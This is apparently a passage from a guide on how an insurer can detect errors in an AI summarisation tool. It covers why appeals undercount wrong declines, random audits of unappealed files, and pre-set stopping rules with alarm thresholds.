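Customers' appeals can reveal wrong decisions, but most people who receive one may never appeal. Suppose an insurer declines 1,000 applicants in a year, 100 of them wrongly because of a faulty summary. Ten of those 100 appeal, as do ten of the 900 it rightly declined. The reviewers uphold all ten correct decisions. They overturn six of the wrong ones but uphold the other four, perhaps because they relied on the same summaries. The appeals have then identified six of the 100 wrong decisions.

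The insurer has overturned 6 of 1,000 declines, or 0.6%, when the true error rate is 10%. The share of appeals that succeeded, 6 of 20 or 30%, would also be a wrong estimate of the error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample. They tend to have stronger cases, more time or better advice.

Applicants are especially unlikely to appeal some errors. The applicant with normal heart tests might assume that the insurer knows about them and has another reason for its decision. An applicant charged too low a premium has no reason to complain. Trends in the number of appeals can also mislead, because appeals may fall when the form becomes harder to find and rise when a newspaper writes about the insurer.

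The remedy is to review a random sample of declines that nobody appealed. In this example there are 980, of which 90 are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about 18 errors, three times as many as a year of appeals revealed. Each appeal is still worth reading closely, because it may expose a kind of error that isn't on the insurer's list.

### A rule for stopping

The insurer should decide before release what would make it stop using the system. Once staff depend on a tool, it is easy to explain away each bad month. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. Investigators had to report any serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours. An insurer could give a similar power to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the tool, with rules such as these:

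| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One error that caused serious, lasting harm | Suspend that use the same day and check similar files |
| 15 or more severe errors among 1,800 files | Have underwriters read every file in full while the team looks for the cause |
| The same result the next month | Stop until a corrected version passes a fresh test |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the old version, or stop until the new one passes |

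A single alarm shouldn't shut the system down permanently. With a 4% chance of a false alarm each month, the insurer has about a 40% chance of at least one in a normal year. False alarms two months in a row would happen less than 0.2% of the time. If the rate has doubled, the chance of at least one alarm within two months is about 96%.

If underwriters make more mistakes without the tool, a long suspension could harm more applicants than the fault did. Before release, while underwriters still regularly work from the file alone, the insurer should therefore measure how often they make severe errors. It also needs enough trained staff to take over during a suspension. After a suspension, it should recheck the decisions that relied on the faulty summaries, starting with people it declined or charged more, since most of them won't know that anything went wrong.
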